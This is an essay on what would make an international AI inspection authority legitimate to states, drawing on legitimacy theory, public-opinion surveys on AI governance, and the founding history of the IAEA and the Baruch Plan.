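Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask what gives an institution the right to rule, which they distinguish from the belief that it has that right. To have that right, its officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them. Those subject to the rules must also have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, meaning reasons that hold whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules, for example, has a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless.

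An AI authority with the right to govern would never get its inspectors into the data centres if states didn't believe it had that right. It is more dangerous for states to believe in an authority that lacks the right. If one state secretly captured the inspectorate while its rival still believed in it, the rival would go on obeying limits that bound nobody else. Members therefore need ways to find out when their belief is mistaken, even though the authority can't start work without it.

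### Three reasons to obey

*Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd 1999) distinguishes three reasons a state might obey a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy, which is the belief that the rule ought to be obeyed.

A coerced state obeys because it fears punishment by someone stronger. Coercion is an inefficient way to keep order, because the enforcer has to watch constantly to prevent compliance from falling, and the use of force causes resentment. The United States might coerce a small country into admitting inspectors by cutting off its supply of AI chips, but no international body could do that to the United States or China.

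A self-interested state obeys an authority because it expects to do better by obeying than by doing anything else. It has no loyalty to the arrangement, so it keeps recalculating and leaves once another option looks better. Restraint in an assurance game works this way, since each state holds back only while it expects to benefit from it.

A state that regards a rule as legitimate obeys it because it thinks it ought to. In Hurd's account, the state has internalised the rule, so obeying becomes a habit and breaking it requires a special reason. This belief also changes what the state takes its interests to be, so it would see no conflict between the rule and its interests. Hurd therefore rejects the common test for legitimacy, which is whether a state obeyed a rule that went against its interests. His main example is the norm of sovereignty, which states largely take for granted. That is hard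 to reconcile with the idea that they are always calculating whether respecting sovereignty benefits them.

All three motives lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one a state is acting on. Hurd considers several kinds of evidence, including how often states comply, the reasons they give, the excuses they make when they break a rule, and whether others defend an institution under threat. He finds none of it conclusive. For an AI authority, the excuses might be the most useful evidence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and so claimed to be acting within the rules. A government that had exceeded a training limit might likewise argue that the inspectors had miscounted. It would be a much more serious problem for the authority if the government denied its right to count at all.

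Hurd thinks that most social structures begin with coercion or self-interest and may later gain legitimacy. An AI authority would have to begin with self-interest. Buchanan and Keohane point out that self-interest alone is a weak basis for support because interests change, and that a moral commitment can preserve support for a valuable institution when they do. In AI, interests could change very quickly if one country made a breakthrough, and it is doubtful that a sense of obligation would hold a great power back at that moment. States' respect for sovereignty is weak evidence that it would, because that norm protects every state that follows it.

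### What would give an AI authority the right to rule?

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an international body legitimate. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it is not enough either, because a weak democracy can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so its consent is not fully voluntary. The same would be true of an AI authority if small countries had to join to get access to advanced models. The whole world cannot vote on what such bodies do either, because there is no global public that debates common problems and no political structure through which it could decide them.

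Their own standard starts with three criteria. The first is minimal moral acceptability, which requires that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. An inspectorate that gave whistleblowers' names to governments that would torture them would fail this criterion.

An institution offers comparative benefit if it provides something states could not otherwise get, and if no feasible alternative would provide much more without unacceptable drawbacks. Those who prefer a regime complex are in effect arguing that a single AI authority would fail this test.

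Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN's overseers were accused of ignoring their own procedures. Another example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI authority that was strict with Brazil and lenient with the United States would have the same defect.

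An institution's claim to authority is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. An institution that fails one may still have a valid claim if the alternatives are bad enough.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the criteria, and they may disagree about what its goals should be. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add requirements about information. The institution must produce reliable information that helps its members coordinate, and it must give the people who hold it to account the information they need in a form they can use. It must also let outsiders challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to hold it to account and for what. This last requirement matters for an institution like the World Bank, which has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors.

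Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. This part of their standard is awkward for an AI authority, which could not do its main job without China. Because China is not a democracy, its consent would add little to the authority's right to rule, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a standard that gives Norway's consent more weight than its own. The standard may correctly describe which institutions deserve support, but it is a poor guide to what would win support for an AI authority.

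The other difficulty is secrecy. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, but inspectors who published what they saw in data centres would soon lose access. An authority could still publish its procedures, the number of inspections in each country and the reasoning behind its findings, and show more to experts the member states had cleared. Governments could then hold it to account fairly well, but the public would have to trust much of its work without being able to check it.

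### How belief forms

In *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn set out a theory of why people believe an international body is legitimate. They look at how much authority the body has, how it makes decisions and what it achieves. Authority matters because people are more likely to question a body's right to overrule their government than its right to hold a conference. Procedure includes who takes part, how openly the body works and whether it treats members alike. Performance includes whether it solves the problem and who benefits.

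Few people observe an international organisation's work directly. They hear about it from governments, campaigners, journalists and the organisation itself, all of whom want to influence what they think. Tallberg and Zürn consider both legitimation and delegitimation, meaning attempts to strengthen or weaken belief in an organisation's legitimacy. The same facts can serve both purposes. Britain might cite the presence of Chinese officials in an AI inspectorate as proof that the inspectorate is fair, while an American senator might cite it as proof of infiltration.

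What counts as a good procedure also depends on the audience. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that the requirements of legitimacy come from the interaction between broader norms and the communities that must accept an institution's authority. For an AI authority, these communities would include US and Chinese security officials, AI companies, and governments without their own frontier AI. Giving companies a seat on the governing board might reassure them but alarm the other groups.

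A new authority would have no record of results, so its legitimacy would at first have to rest on its procedures. Even later, its greatest successes would be hard to see. If limits on training prevented a disaster, nobody could be sure that the disaster would have happened, but the cost of the limits would show up in companies' accounts. Giving the authority some tasks with quick, visible results would help, such as warning members about dangerous flaws in widely used models.

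### Why would a powerful state delegate anything?

Common rules protect small countries, but a great power can often get its way without them. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain that a great power might still want a formal organisation for the benefits of centralisation and independence.

Centralisation means having a permanent structure and staff, so states can pool money and expertise and don't have to arrange a new negotiation for every problem. For example, thirty governments that each wanted to test a new AI model could share the cost of one good laboratory.

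An independent organisation can act within set limits without asking its members each time. It can supply information that no member has shaped, hold assets in trust and settle disputes. States may also accept actions by the organisation that would cause offence if a single state carried them out. Abbott and Snidal call this effect "laundering". China would not let a team of American officials into a data centre, but it might admit international inspectors with an American among them.

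A great power gets these benefits only if it usually leaves the organisation alone. If the United States overruled inspectors whenever it disliked their findings, China would treat them as American officials. Abbott and Snidal accept that independence is never complete, since members can cut the budget, ignore decisions or rewrite the mandate, and powerful members can do so most easily. An international body's independence therefore depends on its strongest members continuing to find that independence useful.

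A body's approval can also persuade people who distrust the state that seeks it. Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) examines why the United States went to the UN Security Council before driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, although it had the military power to act without it. The Council authorised force by 12 votes to 2. China abstained, and the Soviet Union, long a major supplier of arms to Iraq, voted in favour. Thompson argues that support from members with such different interests signalled to foreign leaders that American aims were limited, and to foreign publics that the policy was worth supporting. Seeking approval also constrained the United States somewhat, which a country with larger ambitions would have been less willing to accept.

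An example with invented numbers shows why the mix of members matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's new AI system is safe. A panel of the rival's allies would approve 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A panel that includes the rival's opponents would approve only 60% of safe systems, because some members object for political reasons, and only 10% of unsafe ones. Approval by the allies raises the government's estimate from 50% to 54%, while approval by the mixed panel raises it to 86%. Refusal by the allies lowers the estimate to 20%, while refusal by the mixed panel lowers it only to 31%, since the refusal may have been political.

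This is a serious drawback of Altman's US-led forum. Its approval of an American model would do little to reassure Beijing, even if its tests were excellent. Approval from a forum that included China would be more convincing, but that forum would probably approve fewer models.

Erik Voeten explains the Council's influence differently in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He doubts that governments regard the Council as an impartial judge of law or morality, and argues that they use it to coordinate. When the Council approves a use of force, other governments infer that the United States is staying within limits they can accept. If the United States acts without approval, they have a common signal that it may be time to resist. An AI authority could have this kind of influence without much moral standing if governments expected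 each other to respond to its findings.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that approval informs people. Joseph Grieco and colleagues tested it on Americans in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), using a hypothetical military intervention. Endorsement by an international body mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president but valued the body's involvement.

### The conditions of acceptance and where they conflict

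Taken together, these theories suggest six conditions that make a state more willing to accept a body's authority. Each has a price.

| Condition | What it offers a member | What it can cost the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody can impose a new rule on it | One refusal can block a rule that the others need |
| Limited mandate | Inspectors stay out of unrelated military and commercial matters | The rules fall behind as AI changes |
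| Equal treatment | Its rival gets no exemptions | The same limit for all can preserve the leader's advantage |
| A say in decisions | It can correct errors and protect its interests | Members can delay or weaken findings |
| Exit | A bad bargain need not last for ever | The others have to prepare for a sudden departure |
| Visible benefit | Its leaders can defend membership at home | Support may disappear along with the benefit |

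The clearest conflict is between winning a great power's consent and seeming fair to everyone else. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not have accepted the UN Charter without a veto, and the veto still keeps them from walking out because they can block decisions they could not tolerate. But it also lets them shield themselves and their friends, which other countries resent. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a body lacks integrity if its voting rules stop it from pursuing its own declared goals. If the United States and China each had a veto over an AI authority's findings, they would be more likely to join, but India or Brazil would have less reason to believe that the rules applied to everyone. A veto over new rules would do less damage than a veto over findings, because inspectors could still report breaches of existing rules.

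Equal treatment is also hard to define. A single worldwide limit on the size of training runs would formally treat all countries alike, but nearly all the inspections would take place in the United States and China, which might feel singled out. A country that was catching up could complain that the limit kept it behind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, since it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to the rest. Most countries joined anyway, in return for promises of peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Unequal rules can win acceptance if the disadvantaged states get something in return, but those states then have a grievance whenever the others fail to provide it.

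A narrow mandate reassures members when they sign but may soon become outdated as AI changes. If a treaty limited only the computing power used in training, and developers found ways to get dangerous capabilities with less of it, the authority would be regulating the wrong thing. Letting its staff redefine the limit would solve this, but members would then be bound by rules they had not agreed to. As a compromise, technical experts could propose changes that take effect unless a certain number of members object.

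The right to leave makes joining less frightening, and governments that guard their sovereignty probably won't join without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state could stay in an AI authority while it was behind, learn what it could, and give notice once it had a lead. A longer notice period, with inspections continuing throughout, would better protect the other members, although the departing state could still expel the inspectors.

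Some of these conditions matter more to some states than to others. A country without frontier AI would probably care most about benefits and a say in decisions. The United States and China can get the benefits of AI without an authority, so they would care more about consent, the right to leave and being treated equally with each other.

### What leaders and citizens think of international bodies

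Evidence on belief comes mostly from surveys about existing organisations. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) used a 2017–2019 survey of 860 people in leading positions in government, political parties, business, civil society, the media and research. They came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, with a further group who worked globally. Leiden University's *Elite attitudes and the future of global governance* reports that the researchers found considerable support for international institutions and some confidence in them.

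Citizens had less confidence in global organisations than these leaders did. Researchers compared 599 of the leaders, from all the countries except South Africa, with nearly 8,900 members of the public who had answered parallel questions in the World Values Survey. On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), leaders gave six global organisations an average of 1.8 and citizens gave them 1.4. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6, and narrowest for the WTO, at 0.3. The Philippines was the only country where citizens were more confident than leaders, and the difference there was slight.

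Leaders were also more confident than citizens in their own national governments, again by 0.4. In nearly every setting, differences in trust in domestic institutions helped explain why leaders had more confidence in international bodies than citizens did. An AI authority might therefore lose support over events unrelated to its own conduct, such as a scandal in a national parliament. The elite sample is too small and too carefully selected to represent each country's leaders, and it includes nobody from China's leadership.

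*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, tested whether procedure or performance matters more to an organisation's legitimacy. People in four countries in different parts of the world read descriptions that varied how democratic, expert and fair an organisation was, both in its procedures and in its results. Procedure and performance both affected how legitimate people believed the organisation to be. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies. The researchers concluded that no single reform was likely to be enough.

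The other experiments tested how messages about such organisations affect people's opinions of them. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book on the subject, note that leaders increasingly argue about international organisations in public, but that little is known about how this affects citizens. They had earlier tested praise and criticism of five organisations, including the UN and the IMF, on almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Messages about procedure and messages about performance both changed opinions. Criticism had more effect than praise, and statements by governments and civil society groups had more effect than the organisations' own.

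This last result is discouraging for an AI authority. If an American president attacked the authority, its press office could do little to repair the damage. It would need governments and independent groups in the United States to defend it, and their defense would have less effect than the criticism.

### Surveys on governing AI

The most useful survey on AI included both Americans and Chinese. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate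 how much each one affected people's choices.

Across all seven countries, respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large and varied much more from country to country.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
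|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

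The publics of China and the United States, the two countries an AI authority most needs, were thus the only ones that did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where preferences reflect a country's competitive position. In most countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, but on this issue too, Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules and Americans had no significant preference.

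Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint when respondents rated proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. American, Chinese and European respondents were all fairly favourable to combining safety, government authority and international rules. However, the proposals didn't mention inspectors, a headquarters or members, so the results don't show how people would react to foreign officials in their country's data centres. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention test, although excluding them changed the results little.

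Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, came closer to asking about an institution. In March and April 2025 they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Respondents also cared about competition, with 72% rating the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 and the same share rating their concern about Chinese leadership that highly.

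Each extra point of importance that people attached to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about China went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government, but had no significant connection with choosing a multinational partnership. Concern about China seems to make Americans keener on American control without turning them against international control. The question did not say whether China would belong to the partnership, and the answers might have been quite different if it had.

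Other surveys suggest that voters would give up some competitive advantage for safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that China might take the lead. Outside the two rivals, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This gives other countries a reason to prefer an authority that neither rival leads, though it does not make the EU neutral in Beijing's eyes.

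Governments may face less public pressure over military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found no categorical opposition to military uses of AI. Unexpectedly, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of them. A government that refused to let inspectors near its military systems would probably face little protest at home.

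### What public opinion can and cannot show about governments

Surveys are better at showing what the public would tolerate from a government than at predicting what the government will do. In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so strong public hostility could block an AI authority even if a president wanted it. The surveys show no such hostility, but they also show a weak or absent preference for international rules, and many people have no institution in mind that they would trust. A president who refused to join would therefore risk little.

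Opinion and policy already diverge in both the United States and China. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation, the least consistent with what people want, including Americans. Beijing has founded an international AI organisation, while Chinese respondents prefer national rules. Neither government seems to base its position on international oversight on public opinion.

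Survey answers from China need particular care because people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to favour foreign authority over their government's, even in an anonymous online survey about imaginary proposals. Chinese leaders also do not need to win competitive elections, so even a sincere public preference has fewer ways of affecting what they do. The experiments on praise and criticism suggest that governments can also shape public opinion in both countries. If the two governments reached an agreement and defended it, many of their citizens would probably come to see the authority as more legitimate than they do now.

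Political leaders, security officials and negotiators would make most decisions about inspection, and there is no representative survey of what those in Washington and Beijing would accept. Their past agreements are better evidence because they show what governments gave up when their own secrets and weapons were at stake.

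## How did nuclear rivals come to share an inspection agency?

The United States and the Soviet Union came to share an inspection agency by excluding their own weapons from inspection. In 1946 they failed to agree on an authority that would have controlled every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including their own. In 1957 both became founding members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked other countries' civilian reactors.

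### Two plans in opposite order

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspection would not be enough as long as national governments ran their own nuclear industries. It recommended an international authority that would own or operate every plant producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs.

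Bernard Baruch, the American representative, put a tougher version to the commission on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that might threaten world security. One of its first tasks would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It could also punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working.

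Five days later Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply, which reversed the order of controls and disarmament. He proposed a treaty that would outlaw nuclear weapons and oblige their owners to destroy them within three months (David Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1997). The commission would turn to controls only after that.

Each government had reason to see the other's plan as a trap, because the order of steps would have left it carrying nearly all the risk until the plan was fully in place. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and handed over its nuclear plants while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet uranium was. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check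 whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was doing under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

A neutral headquarters would have solved neither this problem nor the dispute over votes. Soviet delegates objected that the United States would dominate the authority because it could count on a majority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped that majority from punishing it.

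The Soviet Union shifted its position on inspection in late 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files in which a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the system of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch was less flexible and, according to *Time*, seemed to treat the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage.

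On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a "historic agreement". But the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko still objected to the rules on the veto and wanted a decision on banning the weapons first. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto kept the plan from going further.

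Probably no order of steps would have worked. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. In the summer of 1946, the US Congress passed a law that banned sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed. In June 1947, the Soviet Union proposed a system of reporting and inspection much like the one most countries accepted twenty years later, except that the Soviet proposal would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate.

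### Starting with something smaller

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs. Inspectors could no longer be confident of finding every weapon or store of fissile material that a superpower might have hidden, so nobody could verify complete disarmament. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the General Assembly, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would contribute some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped this would gradually shrink the stocks available for weapons, and argued that work could begin without the suspicion that a complete worldwide inspection system would cause.

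Molotov pointed out that spreading nuclear technology would also spread the material for bombs. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the problem better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found".

In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It drafted a statute with seven friendly countries, five of which it had invited because they produced uranium. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, perhaps because it preferred to shape the agency from inside rather than leave it to the West. Stalin's death in 1953 also mattered. Fischer, who helped negotiate the statute and then worked for the IAEA until 1981, thinks such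 an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

The drafting group grew to twelve in February 1956, when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined. That October, 81 countries approved the statute. Bernhard Bechhoefer, one of the American negotiators, wrote that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded" (quoted in the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*).

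Eisenhower's bank never operated on the scale he had imagined. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Many members of Congress also preferred to supply other countries directly, so that they could choose who received American material. That left the IAEA to promote nuclear technology and inspect its use.

### Why Vienna?

Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro competed for the agency's headquarters. Some Americans wanted it in the United States. In March 1956 Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued for New York, according to the commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956).

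Austria began seeking votes the same month. The four powers that had occupied it after the Second World War had left only the year before, and it wanted to mark its return as an independent country. A senior Austrian diplomat later told colleagues that only Mexico had noticed when Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and that with an international organisation in Vienna, the world would notice if it happened again.

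By late May Vienna was "far in the lead", according to a declassified State Department memorandum, *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*. India, the Soviet bloc and many Western European countries supported it. US officials had narrowed their choice to Vienna and Geneva. Geneva had better technical facilities, but the officials expected to lose a campaign against Vienna and feared that Moscow would use American opposition to tell Austrians that the West had abandoned them. They expected the Austrian ambassador to argue that his country was neutral only in military matters and, unlike Switzerland, belonged to the UN. Austria was also willing to provide whatever facilities the agency wanted.

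Neutrality was one of several reasons for choosing Vienna, as the historians Sarah Knoll and Elisabeth Röhrlich show in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations* (2024). It was a main reason for Moscow, which first suggested Vienna but would also have accepted Geneva. Washington saw it as closer to a drawback. In 1955 the US government had refused to hold a summit in Vienna because it did not want neutrality to look attractive to other countries. The State Department came to accept Vienna because it saw Austria as politically Western and thought it risky to deny the Austrians support that Moscow was ready to give.

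The rivals accepted Vienna for different reasons. Moscow valued a host outside NATO, while Washington wanted Austria to remain friendly. Neither seems to have thought that Austria would become the other's tool, and this mattered more than whether they agreed on what Austrian neutrality meant. The agency also expected to store large amounts of fissile material, and Fischer writes that this favored a neutral site on the frontier between East and West.

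The agreement on Vienna was tested in the autumn of 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary and Austria took in refugees. The Austrian government feared that Moscow would withdraw its support, but it did not. The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member has a seat, confirmed Vienna in October 1957. The headquarters agreement followed in December and provided buildings, tax exemptions and favourable terms for staff pensions. In July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain together asked Austria to host a planned organisation to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, as the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reported. They never created it, but the request suggests that Vienna had already become an easy choice for them.

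The United States and the Soviet Union found it harder to agree on a director for the IAEA. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, and often mentioned Harry Brynielsson, who ran Sweden's atomic energy company. The United States proposed Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman. The Soviets stated for the record that they preferred a neutral candidate but did not force a vote, apparently in return for a Czechoslovak as the first chairman of the agency's board. Cole became director, and the IAEA opened in a neutral country.

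### Who decides, and who can punish?

The Board of Governors, not the General Conference, makes most of the IAEA's important decisions. Its first 23 seats followed a formula that India devised.

| Seats | How countries qualified | First holders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced in nuclear technology | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 | The most advanced in regions without one of the top five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
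| 2 | Uranium producers | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | Supplier of technical help | Sweden |
| 10 | Election by the General Conference | Countries from different regions |

The formula gave the strongest countries near-permanent seats without naming them, so the list could change as technology spread. It also gave India a lasting seat. The Board now has 35 members, but the principle has survived. The United States had enough votes to keep the People's Republic of China out until 1971, and China joined only in the 1980s.

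No country has a veto on the Board, which approves inspection agreements and judges whether a state has broken one. The Board reports breaches to the Security Council, where the permanent members do have vetoes. Baruch had wanted no veto over the punishment of violators, and Moscow had refused. Under the IAEA's statute, a great power could not block a finding against an ally, but it could still veto the Council's punishment of that ally.

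The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered on the early Board. In June 1958, the Board voted 17 to 6 against a Soviet-backed Indian proposal to delay creating a department of inspectors. Such a majority invites accusations of bias, like those Iran has made more recently. Moscow could accept being outvoted because membership alone gave the agency no right to inspect a country and obliged a state only to pay its share of the budget.

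### Help in return for inspection

A country that received nuclear material or equipment through the IAEA had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to let inspectors check. This arrangement would give countries without a nuclear industry reactors, training and expertise, while giving suppliers some assurance about where their technology ended up.

India led the resistance to this bargain. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who represented it, complained that the rules on plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate countries that accepted help. India also thought it unfair to inspect imported natural uranium, since countries with their own deposits would escape inspection. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism. India did win a clause limiting the agency's powers to those relevant to each project.

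Even when governments accepted inspectors, they restricted them closely. Under rules that the Board approved in 1961, a state could reject a particular inspector, send its own officials along and decide which routes the inspector took. It normally had at least a week's notice. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners examining their most advanced industries, especially because the nuclear powers were exempt.

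The bargain was weak at first because countries could get help elsewhere. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and the Soviet Union was offering reactors without inspections. The IAEA gained leverage in the 1960s, when the United States began to require its inspections in new and amended agreements outside Western Europe. Every American partner except Japan objected, but they gave way because they depended on American supplies.

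One of the agency's most useful powers came from a clause Thailand proposed at the 1956 conference, allowing a state to ask for inspection of any of its own nuclear activities. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some delegates had thought it naive, wondering why a government would choose to be inspected.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

When the Soviet Union joined the negotiations in 1955, it supported strong inspections in principle, but it soon lost interest. In 1958 the United States agreed that EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, could inspect its own members. For nearly twenty years, this kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe, including West Germany, the country Moscow distrusted most. The Soviet Union therefore had even less reason to build up the IAEA's inspection system.

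In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly voted to extend inspections to large reactors. Its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told the Board that Moscow had always regarded inspection as the agency's most important task.

Several things had changed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, and they were looking for ways to cooperate. Moscow had also fallen out with China after helping it develop a bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that his government had packed a prototype weapon for shipment to China and cancelled the delivery at the last moment. But Fischer considers fear of West Germany the underlying cause, and the diplomacy of the next few years supports his view.

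West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as a condition of joining NATO. *The Long Shadow of the Past* explains that in the early 1960s, however, NATO discussed a nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, which would have given the West Germans a limited say over nuclear weapons. In an East German record published by the Wilson Center, the Soviet official Kuznetsov said the Americans feared that West Germany might obtain nuclear weapons and escape their control. He was explaining Soviet policy to an ally, so the record is better evidence of Soviet beliefs than of American ones.

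Serious secret talks on a treaty began in 1966. In *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (1999) describes how the two sides moved toward agreement. The Soviets wanted a ban on giving nuclear weapons to groups of states as well as to single countries, which would rule out the NATO fleet. The Americans became willing to give up the fleet but insisted on keeping NATO's existing arrangements. The Soviets decided that consultations within NATO need not prevent a treaty. According to Ifri (2017), a French research institute, the two governments worked closely on the wording so that it would restrain other countries without disturbing NATO's existing arrangements.

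They still disagreed about who should inspect Western Europe. The Soviet Union had once resisted inspections but was now pressing for more of them. In April 1967 the US intelligence official Thomas Hughes (1967) reported in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* that Moscow wanted the treaty to mention only the IAEA, while West Germany and other EURATOM members resisted IAEA inspectors. Poland and Czechoslovakia had already offered to open all their nuclear activities to the IAEA if West Germany did the same.

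The IAEA grew quickly once both superpowers supported it. In mid-1964 it had inspection agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and several other plants. Moscow had come to see the inspectors as useful, although they were no more neutral than before.

### How far does the case carry over to AI?

The IAEA's early history mainly shows that two rivals can cooperate to restrain other countries without having to restrain each other. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from about 50 to 1,700. Fischer concedes that for nearly forty years the agency was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race".

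An AI authority that inspected data centres in the United States and China would be much closer to the Baruch Plan or the Soviet proposal of 1947, both of which failed. The dispute over the order of steps could easily return. The country ahead in AI would want inspectors in place before it slowed down, while the country behind would fear that inspectors would expose its secrets and leave its rival in front. If both countries took small steps at the same time, the risk would be spread more evenly than under either of the 1946 plans.

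The superpowers did sometimes open a few of their own plants to inspectors. In 1962 the United States invited the IAEA to practise its methods on four American reactors. Joint tests of AI models already on sale could give an AI authority similar practice.

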